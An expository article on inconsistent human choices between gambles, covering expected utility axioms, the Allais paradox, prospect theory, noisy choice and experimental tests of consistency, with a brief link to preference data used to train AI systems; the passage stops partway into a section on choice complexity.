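# Inconsistent human choices between gambles and what they mean for eliciting preferences

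## Gambles, preferences and consistency

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain about the outcome. Its standard object is the gamble, or lottery, which is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Economists and psychologists ask people to choose between gambles to try to work out how much they value the things at stake and how much risk they will accept to get them. But people's answers often conflict. The same person may choose differently when a question is repeated or asked in a different form, and some people consistently give answers that no single scale of values can explain. Anyone who has to act on a person's behalf, which now includes developers who train AI systems on human choices, needs to know how much such answers still reveal about what that person wants.

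### Expected value and expected utility

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) give a typical question in *Prospect Theory*: would you rather have a 50% chance of 1,000 Israeli pounds, with nothing otherwise, or 450 pounds for sure? A gamble's expected value is its average payout, with each amount weighted by its probability. For this gamble it is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 pounds, so a person who cared only about the average would gamble.

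Many people would take the 450, and expected utility offers a reason. It is the same average taken over how much the person values each amount, which theorists write as a utility function u:

U(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose that a person's utility for money is the square root of the amount. The sure 450 pounds has a utility of about 21.2 for her, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of 31.6, or 15.8, so she takes the sure money. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble, the smallest sure amount she would accept in its place, is 250 pounds, because the square root of 250 is also 15.8. Economists call her risk averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same expected value. In expected utility theory, a person is risk averse exactly when her utility function flattens out as the amounts grow.

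### The axioms, and how to read a utility function off choices

The square root was an assumption. To replace it with a measured function, a researcher needs the person's preferences to be consistent, which decision theorists define with a few axioms. In the table, A ≽ B means that the person finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B means that she finds them equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise.

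| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her ranking has no loops | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some mix of the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves their order alone | If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |
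| Dominance | A gamble with at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome is at least as good | If P(x or better) under A is at least P(x or better) under B for every x, then A ≽ B |

Dominance is the least disputed principle. Nobody has an obvious reason to prefer a 40% chance of $100 to a 50% chance of $100. Dominance also follows from independence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Descriptive Decision Theory*, 2017), so expected utility theory does not need it as a separate assumption.

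Completeness is a more doubtful assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the modern theory, called completeness "very dubious" as an idealisation of reality. An experiment that forces participants to choose can hide this problem, because the researcher records a preference even where there may have been none.

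People find continuity hard to accept when one of the outcomes is terrible. Hardly anyone says they would take some chance of death for $10. Yet people do cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which is the same kind of gamble with a very small chance of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if she ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary in the same way that those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

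The proof also suggests a way to find u, the standard gamble. Take a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An interviewer offers her either Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and moves the chance of Cardiff up and down until she has no preference either way. Say that this happens at 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, and the utility of Bangkok must be

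u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The answer, 3/4, is the probability equivalent of Bangkok. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is also three quarters of the way up.

The interviewer can now predict choices that she never asked about. An 80% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has 0.5, so the traveller should take the first gamble. This prediction depends on independence, which allows the interviewer to replace Bangkok, inside a larger gamble, with the lottery that the traveller found equally good. It depends just as much on the single answer of 3/4. If the traveller had said 0.6 on another day, the interviewer would have predicted the opposite choice, since 0.8 × 0.6 is only 0.48.

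The number also cannot be used to compare how strongly different people want something. Two travellers may both answer 3/4 even though one longs for Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which, he claimed, many sensible people violate independence. The first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Allais expected many people to choose the sure $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

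Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with smaller amounts, at a time when the median Israeli family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Their 72 respondents saw the options listed as amounts and probabilities, but the structure is easier to see as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 18% |
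| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

Respondents chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. The last column is the same for both options in each pair, so under independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who takes B should also take D. Yet 61% of the respondents took B and C.

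No utility function fits both preferences, however cautious or greedy the person is. With u(0) = 0, a preference for B over A means that u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). A preference for C over D means the reverse, 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

Allais also had a simpler form, the common-ratio problem. Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people 3,000 pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure money. They then divided both probabilities of winning by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% chose the gamble on 4,000. Under expected utility, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change which option a person prefers. Yet the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than four fifths of u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less.

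The effect also occurs when neither gamble is a sure thing. When 66 people chose between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, 86% preferred the likelier prize, but when the chances were cut to 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% preferred the larger one. People trained in finance show the effect too. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers at a workshop an Allais-type pair of choices with payoffs that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% chose the combination that violates independence.

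The founders of the subject disagreed about whether these people are making a mistake. Allais thought that his respondents were reasonable and that the axiom was too strong. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms include a close relative of independence, gave the same answers when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he decided that he had made an error, much like an error in logic, and changed his answers. Others defend the answers by redescribing the outcomes. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 brings regret, which makes it worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, B and C are compatible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone willing to redescribe outcomes freely can make any set of choices consistent, so a requirement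 of consistency would rule nothing out.

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, describes how people choose rather than how they should. A value function replaces utility and measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position. It flattens out in both directions and is steeper for losses. A weighting function replaces the probabilities, exaggerating small ones and shrinking moderate and large ones. In their 1992 paper Tversky and Kahneman fitted both functions to the choices of 25 graduate students, and the median student valued a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25x^0.88. With the median weighting for gains, w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) and γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts for about 5.5% and a 99% chance for about 91%. The same numbers match people's usual choices in the common-ratio problem. If 4,000 for sure is worth 1, the sure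 3,000 is worth 0.78 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61. When both probabilities are divided by four, the 3,000 gamble is worth 0.23 and the 4,000 gamble 0.26. The theory also accounts for a fourfold pattern that 22 of the 25 students showed. They avoided risk when facing likely gains or unlikely losses and sought it when facing unlikely gains or likely losses, a pattern under which the same person may consistently buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

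### Choices that vary at random

Both theories, as stated so far, are deterministic, so a person offered the same gambles on two different days should make the same choices. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by repeating six of their gambles in sessions several days apart. The cash equivalents implied by the students' choices in one session correlated with those from the next at only 0.55 on average, even though the students chose carefully and the computer detected contradictory answers and repeated the question.

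Economists therefore usually add a rule for random choice. The commonest is the logit:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−η[U(A) − U(B)]))

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A over B, and η is her precision, which measures how reliably she picks the better option. When η is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option. As η grows, her choices approach those of the deterministic chooser in the theory. If A is better by one unit of utility, a person with η = 3 chooses it 95% of the time, one with η = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. If each of them faces the choice twice and the two answers are independent, they will contradict themselves about 9%, 39% and 50% of the time, respectively.

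Precision and the utility gap enter the formula only as a product. A person who cares a great deal but finds the question confusing may therefore split her answers the same way as someone who understands it perfectly but hardly minds which option she gets, and nobody can tell them apart from the split alone.

Random choice does not explain every inconsistency. In the ticket example, the gap in expected utility between B and A is 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500), the same as the gap between D and C. A logit chooser with expected utility and a fixed η must therefore choose B as often as D, whatever her utilities. But 82% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose B, and only 17% chose D. In the common-ratio problem, noise can produce part of the pattern, because dividing the probabilities also divides the utility gap.

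Inconsistency can mean several things, and it matters which one a researcher has found. One is a reversal on repeat, where a person answers the same question differently when asked again. If the reversal comes from random variation, as in a logit model, asking the question more times and averaging the answers will reduce its effect.

Averaging a person's answers does not resolve inconsistencies caused by the wording of the question. The standard theory assumes that equivalent descriptions of a choice produce the same preference, but they often do not. One reason is that people treat gains and losses differently. Among respondents, 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% risk of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. A researcher who describes the same final sums as losses from a higher starting point, instead of gains from a lower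 one, can therefore expect some answers to reverse. Each version may get a stable answer, and the researcher then has to decide which one to believe.

A conflict with an axiom shows up only when answers to different questions are compared. Someone who always chooses B over A and C over D gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, and rewording the questions may not change her choices either. But no utility function fits both choices. If a researcher fits one anyway, it will mispredict at least one of the choices used to fit it.

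### Why consistency should matter: the money pump

People can live with contradictory preferences, but the oldest objection to having them is that they cost money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because each time the more prestigious title matters more to her than an extra $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because a $1,000 difference is large enough to outweigh the title. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

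The dean has already offered her the full professorship. She pays him a $20 bribe to switch to the assistant post, which she likes better. She pays another $20 for the associate post, which she prefers to the assistant post, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship. She has made only trades she wanted, but she now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can take her through the same trades again.

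Experiments have produced cyclic preferences. In 1969 Tversky offered people a series of gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Some people always chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the difference in probability was hard to see, but chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference was obvious. Researchers still disagree about how common such cycles are.

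The main reply to the money pump is that a victim who knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid it by reasoning backwards from the end. At the last offer, the academic would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second offer would eventually leave her with that post and less money. She prefers the assistant post to that outcome, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts only the first trade and keeps a post that she prefers to her original one.

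Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for a small payment to let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards as before, she sees that she would accept the assistant post at the last offer, so she would accept the associate post at the second to avoid it. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate post, and she would rather pay a little and stay a full professor. Because she foresees all this, she pays for a post she could have kept without paying.

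Her one remaining way out is to resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to the plan. Defenders of this resolute choice have to explain why she should turn down the assistant post at the last offer, when she prefers it. If keeping to a plan matters that much to her, then arguably the description of the outcomes should include it, and her preferences were never circular.

The revised money pump is a strong argument about ideal rationality, at least against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson claims there are also compelling versions for completeness and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The argument is a weaker guide to actual people because it assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout the series of offers. A person whose answers vary at random has no fixed cycle to exploit. She loses money instead by sometimes choosing the option she likes less.

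### Stated and revealed preference

Most of the answers described so far are stated preferences, which people report in words, ratings or comparisons that have no consequences for them. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices whose consequences the person bears. Kahneman and Tversky knew that their reliance on stated preferences could be criticized. They defended it by arguing that field data are too crude to measure utilities, that laboratory gambles for small sums have oddities of their own, and that people mostly know how they would choose and have no special reason to hide it.

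Later evidence supports them for gambles of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman report that the major violations of expected utility appear with and without real payments. In one of their studies, 98 Stanford students chose between bets on a football game, and a tenth of them were paid according to one of their choices. The most common pattern of answers again violated independence. But the payments in such experiments are usually small compared with people's incomes, and similar results with and without payment for a $30 bet are weak evidence about choices of a career or a medical treatment.

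Researchers also disagree about what a preference is. Some economists define preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A over B. On this definition preferences are complete, since people always end up choosing something, but it is hard to say that anyone chose what she did not prefer. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgment that helps to explain choice. On this view a choice is evidence of a preference, but it can mislead. Anyone who hopes to correct a person's errors before acting on her behalf needs a view of this second kind.

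Developers of AI systems use human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful refusal, but most people can look at two answers and say which they like better. Developers collect many such comparisons, fit a model that predicts them, and train the system to produce answers that the model scores highly. The comparisons are nearly always stated preferences, since the people who make them are seldom affected by which answer they pick.

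## Testing whether a person's choices are consistent

A researcher can check whether someone's choices are consistent by repeating a question, including a question with an obviously better option, asking for every comparison among a few gambles to look for a cycle, or giving the person a budget and varying the prices. People sometimes fail each of these checks, so a researcher can learn very little from a single failure.

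### Repeating a question

In 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee used repeated choices in one of the first laboratory measurements of utility. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen played a kind of poker dice for small change. The experimenters showed a hand such as 66431, a pair, and gave the odds of beating it with five dice. A player could refuse the gamble, or accept it and win a stated amount if he beat the hand but lose 5 cents if he didn't.

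Mosteller and Nogee made each player the same offers several times and recorded how often he accepted. As Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) explain in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, the reasoning is that a person picks the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and picks each option half the time if he is indifferent. Mosteller and Nogee therefore expected players to contradict themselves. They took the idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had argued in 1927 that people's comparisons fluctuate because of errors, distraction and changes in sensitivity.

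How often people reverse their choice when an offer is repeated depends on the gamble. A player who accepts an offer half the time will reverse their choice on half of the repeats, but will almost never do so if the prize is far larger. A researcher can therefore get a high or low reversal rate by choosing different gambles.

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave business students at Wharton 12 choices between gambles and then repeated one of them. Of 348 students, 31.6% chose differently the second time, which Camerer called "distressingly close" to the 50% that random answers would produce. Students who played one of their gambles for money reversed as often as those who did not. Students reversed less often when the repeat came sooner. Of the 112 who had at most three other pairs between the two presentations, 24.1% reversed. Of the 30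 who saw the pair twice in a row, 13.3% reversed, though that is only four people.

Camerer's choice of gambles may explain part of the high overall rate. When the stakes were small, he gave both gambles in a pair the same expected value, so many students may have had little reason to prefer one over the other. He compared his result with the 26.5% that Starmer and Sugden reported in 1987.

Repeating one question can measure a group's consistency but gives almost no information about any one person, so other researchers have repeated whole sets of questions. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave participants the same 100 pairs of gambles on two separate occasions. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, ran two experiments with more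 repetitions. The 155 people analysed in the first went through the same 47 pairs four times in one sitting, with outcomes between a loss of £1 and a gain of £5. Any two of a person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people answered the same 72 questions 12 times over three days, and agreement was 76.0%.

Spicer and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions might cause some of the reversals, because the gambles a person has just seen can change how good the next one looks. They repeated some rounds in the same order and some in a different one, but changing the order made no difference. People contradicted themselves more when more rounds separated the two answers and, in the first experiment, when the gambles were closer in expected value.

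### Comparing reversal rates

Experimenters who repeat questions a different number of times report figures that look further apart than they are. Suppose that a person picks option A with probability p each time, independently of her earlier answers. Two answers differ if she picks A and then B, or B and then A:

P(two answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

Turning this round, a reversal rate of r implies that she gives her more usual answer with probability

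p = (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2

A rate of 25% therefore implies a p of about 0.85. If the experimenter asks her five times, the chance that her answers are not all the same is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, or about 55%. So a researcher who asks each question twice could report that people contradict themselves a quarter of the time, while one who asks five times could report that they do so more than half the time, even if the underlying behaviour is the same.

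The table shows the formula's results for the experiments above and for two others that Spicer and colleagues cite, Hey (2001) and Glöckner and Pachur (2012).

| Experiment | What was compared | Answers that differ | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer | One pair, asked twice in a sitting | 31.6% | 0.80 |
| Starmer and Sugden, 1987 | Repeated pairs | 26.5% | 0.84 |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 72 pairs, 12 times over three days | 24.0% | 0.86 |
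| Glöckner and Pachur, 2012 | Some of the same pairs, asked twice | 21% | 0.88 |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 47 pairs, four times in a sitting | 19.3% | 0.89 |
| Hey, 2001 | Similar pairs, in successive rounds | 10.2% | 0.95 |

The implied p is only a summary, because it is calculated as if every question were equally uncertain. Take a person who is sure of her answer to half of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. She also reverses on 25% of repeats, just like someone with a p of about 0.85 on every question. But if the researcher asks everything five times, she will give mixed answers to 47% of the questions, and the other person to 55%. Telling them apart takes at least four rounds, because with three, both would give mixed answers to 37.5% of the questions.

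Short tests also give unreliable results for individuals. With ten repeated questions, someone whose long-run reversal rate is 25% will show no reversals about 6% of the time and five or more about 8% of the time.

A person can get a perfect score without weighing up the gambles. She may remember her earlier answers, which would help to explain why Camerer's students reversed less when the two presentations were close together. She may also be following a simple rule, such as always avoiding the gamble with the larger chance of the worst outcome. Inviting someone to change an answer is a much weaker check than asking again. When Camerer let 80 students change their choice in the pair they were about to play for money, only two did.

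Reversal rates also provide a baseline for tests of the axioms, because some apparent violations will be noise. Two of Camerer's pairs, with large imaginary prizes, illustrate this.

| Pair | Gamble | Nothing | $10,000 | $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safer | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | Riskier | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | Safer | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | Riskier | 30% | 0% | 70% |

In both pairs, the riskier gamble has a 40 percentage point lower probability of paying $10,000 than the safer one, and a 20 point higher probability of each of the other outcomes, nothing and $25,000. Expected utility theory therefore implies that a person who chooses the safer gamble in one pair should choose it in the other. Of 58 students, 83% chose the safer gamble in both pairs or the riskier gamble in both. This is close to the 86.7% who made the same choice when shown an identical pair twice in a row, so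 the number of conflicts is unsurprising.

If the inconsistent choices were random slips, they should go both ways about equally often, but 14% of the students took the safer gamble in pair 1 and the riskier one in pair 2, and only 3% did the opposite. That is roughly eight students against two, which is weak evidence by itself. But Camerer found that the two directions were generally unequal across his comparisons, so random slips alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

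### Including an option that is better in every respect

A pair in which one gamble dominates the other can reveal a mistake even if it is shown only once. Spicer and colleagues used such pairs to find people who were not paying attention. Their first experiment included three of these pairs, each shown four times, and they kept only the participants who chose the better gamble at least 10 times out of 12. Someone choosing at random would do that about 2% of the time. Eleven of the 166 participants failed this test. In the second experiment, which required 20 out of 24, one of 29 failed.

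People are much worse at choosing the better option when it is harder to see. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman described two lotteries in which the colour of a marble drawn from a box determined the payment. In the first version, both boxes had the same percentage of each colour.

| Option | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

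B is at least as good as A in every column, and all 88 respondents chose it. For another group, Tversky and Kahneman combined the marbles that paid the same amount. A became a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. B became a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. The probabilities of each payment were unchanged, but 58% of the 124 respondents in this group chose A, the worse option. A's description listed two ways to win and one way to lose, while B's listed one way to win and two ways to lose.

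These choices might still be slips that people would correct on another occasion. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, tested this by repeating questions. Their model assumes that a person has one true preference within a block of questions but sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. Suppose 100 people answer a disguised dominance question twice, and 57 choose the worse gamble both times, 25 choose the better one both times and 18 switch. If everyone slips with the same probability e, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and e is 10%. If all 100 really preferred the better gamble, only about one of them would choose the worse one twice. For 57 to do so, about 70 must prefer the worse gamble as described.

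Those numbers are only an illustration, but Birnbaum and Bahra found a similar pattern: after correcting for random error, most individuals systematically violated dominance. This counts against the 1992 version of prospect theory, which implies that people never prefer a dominated gamble. It also counts against treating every dominance violation as carelessness, since a careful reader can misjudge the same description in the same way each time.

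Passing an easy dominance check shows little more than that a person has read the question and prefers more money to less. It doesn't show how much risk the person would accept for a larger prize, because choosing the dominant gamble involves no trade-off. Second-order dominance is unsuitable as a check because it ranks gambles only for people who dislike risk, so someone who enjoys risk can choose the lower-ranked gamble without making a mistake. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) classes ordinary dominance questions as easy but second-order dominance questions as hard.

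### Looking for cycles

A test of transitivity needs at least three questions. Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which some people's choices formed a cycle, used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc without printing the numbers, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Someone who always chose the higher expected value would pick the later gamble in every pair, so their choices would never form a cycle.

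Tversky asked each question 20 times and looked for cycles in the majority answers. He had selected his eight participants from a group of 18 because their answers in a preliminary session made them seem likely to show such cycles. The results therefore show that these cycles can happen, but not how common they are.

A person's majority answers can also form a cycle even if her preferences are never cyclic. Suppose her ranking of three gambles depends on her mood. From best to worst, it is (a, b, c), (b, c, a) or (c, a, b), each a third of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a two thirds of the time each.

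Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used a test that allows for this. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a". However often a person changes from one transitive ranking to another, therefore,

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

The moody chooser scores exactly at this limit, with 3 × 2/3 = 2. Someone with a genuine cycle who gives her preferred answer 90% of the time would score 2.7 and fail. Regenwetter and his coauthors applied such inequalities to repeated choices, including choices between gambles modelled on Tversky's, and found that almost everyone passed after allowing for sampling error. They concluded that people's answers are compatible with variation among transitive rankings.

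Someone with cyclic preferences can also pass this test, so passing doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. If a person with cyclic preferences chooses noisily and gives each preferred answer only 60% of the time, her score is 1.8. Birnbaum replied in 2011 that choice proportions can hide cycles altogether. Suppose that half the time a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other half she has the reverse preferences. Her preferences are always cyclic, but all her choice proportions are 50%, so her score is 1.5. Birnbaum wanted researchers to look instead at the combination of answers that a person gives in each round, where her cycles would be visible. Regenwetter and his coauthors answered that a mixture of transitive rankings was the simpler explanation of the data.

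The dispute has continued with other gambles. In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) reported cycles among gambles designed so that each usually paid more than the next, and the last usually paid more than the first. The economist Humphrey also points to experiments in which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found significant violations of transitivity that fit regret theory. In this theory, people compare what they would win with what they would have won by choosing differently, and large regrets matter disproportionately more than small ones. Three gambles on a draw from three tickets show how this can produce a cycle.

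| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $20 | $30 |

Someone who chooses A over B misses out on $20 if the second ticket comes up. If she chooses B, she misses out on $10 if either of the other two tickets comes up. If she minds one $20 regret more than two $10 regrets, she chooses B. By the same reasoning, she chooses C over B and A over C. Under expected utility theory, she should be indifferent among all three, since each pays $10, $20 or $30 with equal probability.

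Passing a transitivity test shows only that a participant's answers fit some ranking, which may not reflect their preferences. For example, a participant who always picked the gamble whose label came first in the alphabet would pass.

### Varying a budget

A person's choice between two gambles shows which one they prefer, but not how much a mistake costs them. Economists measure that cost by giving people a budget to divide between two accounts, x and y. A coin toss then decides which account pays out. The experimenter changes the prices of the accounts over a series of rounds.

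Suppose that in one round a dollar in x costs 1 token, a dollar in y costs 2, and a participant has 100 tokens. She buys $20 in x and $40 in y. In the next round the prices are swapped, and she buys $40 in x and $20 in y. In the first round she could have bought the second combination for 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 tokens, but she spent 100 on the first. In the second round she turned down the first combination when it cost 80. If she likes having more money in an account, no utility function can explain both choices.

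The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a way to measure how serious such a contradiction is. The researcher imagines shrinking all the budgets by the same proportion, and treats a rejected combination as affordable only if it fits into the smaller budget. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of the budgets at which the contradictions disappear. Here they disappear at 80 tokens, so the index is 0.8. A person with no contradictions scores 1. Roughly, a score of 0.8 means she could be wasting a fifth of her budget by choosing inconsistently.

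Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 budgets of this kind to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. The average index was 0.88. Average scores were higher among men, younger people, people with more education and people with higher incomes. People whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after the economists adjusted for other differences such as income and education. This suggests that the index reflects more than how people behave in the experiment, but it does not prove that inconsistent choices made people poorer.

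A high index is good evidence of consistency only if the budgets made it easy for people to contradict themselves. If one budget lies entirely inside another, someone can divide her tokens at random in both without contradicting herself, because the combination she chose from the larger budget was not available in the smaller one. Experimenters therefore use many budgets that cross, and compare people's indices with those of simulated subjects who choose at random.

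A person can also choose badly and still get a perfect score on the index. A participant who puts everything into x in every round scores 1, because her choices fit a utility function that depends only on x. But when x costs 2 tokens and y costs 1, she buys an even chance of $50 and turns down an even chance of $100. The index tests only whether some utility function over the two accounts fits her choices, and expected utility requires much more than that. Andreoni and Harbaugh (2009) instead had participants trade the chance of winning against the size of the prize. On their budget lines a larger prize always comes with a lower chance of winning, so choices directly show how a person balances the two.

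### People who switch on purpose

In most of these checks, a changed answer is taken to be an accident or a change of mind. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, considered whether people might want to give different answers. They repeated some questions with other questions in between, as earlier experimenters had done. They also asked questions several times in a row, after telling participants that they would. A large majority of participants gave different answers in both cases, and switching in one was strongly correlated with switching in the other.

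Someone who changes an answer she gave a moment ago, to a question she knows is the same, may be hedging. She is unlikely to have forgotten her earlier answer or to have changed her tastes in between. If the experimenter will pay out one answer chosen at random, picking A twice and B once gives her a two-thirds chance of playing A and a one-third chance of playing B.

Under expected utility theory, a person has no reason to choose a random mixture of gambles A and B unless she is indifferent between them. A mixture that gives A with probability q and B otherwise has utility qU(A) + (1 − q)U(B), which cannot exceed the utility of the better gamble. A person who strictly prefers the mixture to both A and B therefore violates independence.

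If a person changes her answer when a question is openly repeated, that is not conclusive evidence that she wants to randomize. She might be evaluating the gambles afresh each time, with some random error, or varying her answers out of boredom. A more direct test is to offer her the option to randomize. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied from row to row, and let them randomize between the two in any row. If the varying option improves steadily, someone who follows expected utility should be indifferent in at most one row. Most participants chose to randomize in most of the questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva describe as very large.

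Deliberate switching may also depend on the features of the gambles. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the original finding and could not explain the switching by task difficulty or cognitive load. Participants tended to randomize when prominent features conflicted, such as the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes.

A researcher trying to learn a person's preferences needs to know whether she switches answers by mistake or on purpose. If she chooses gamble A in 70% of repeats because she makes mistakes, it is sensible to record a preference for A. If she wants a 70% chance of A, recording that preference gives her something she did not ask for. Consistent answers can also be hard to interpret when she knows that a question will be repeated, since she may simply want to appear consistent. The researcher can hide the repeats and offer a mixture of the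 two gambles as a third answer.

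## Measuring how complex a choice between gambles is

People reverse their answers on some questions far more than on others. Sometimes they do so because the two gambles are worth nearly the same to them. At other times one gamble would suit them much better, but they struggle to work out which. The complexity of a choice is how hard it is to work this out. If researchers could measure complexity from the amounts and probabilities alone, they would know how far to trust an answer before asking the question.

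### Gambles with more outcomes

Most early experiments varied a single feature, the number of different amounts a gamble could pay. In 1999 the economists Steffen Huck and Georg Weizsäcker found that people chose less reliably when gambles had more outcomes, and that they chose those gambles less often. The lower reliability may explain why they chose them less often. Much of the later research tests whether people dislike complex gambles (what economists call complexity aversion) or merely choose among them less reliably.

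Adding outcomes to a gamble usually changes its risk too. In 2002, Doron Sonsino, Uri Benzion and Galit Mador addressed this by making the complex gamble the safer one. They took a gamble with three outcomes and built a second that pays the average of two plays of the first. For example, a gamble that pays $0, $30 or $90 with equal chances becomes one that pays $0, $15, $30, $45, $60 or $90. The expected value is still $40, but the variance, which measures how widely the payouts are spread, falls by half.

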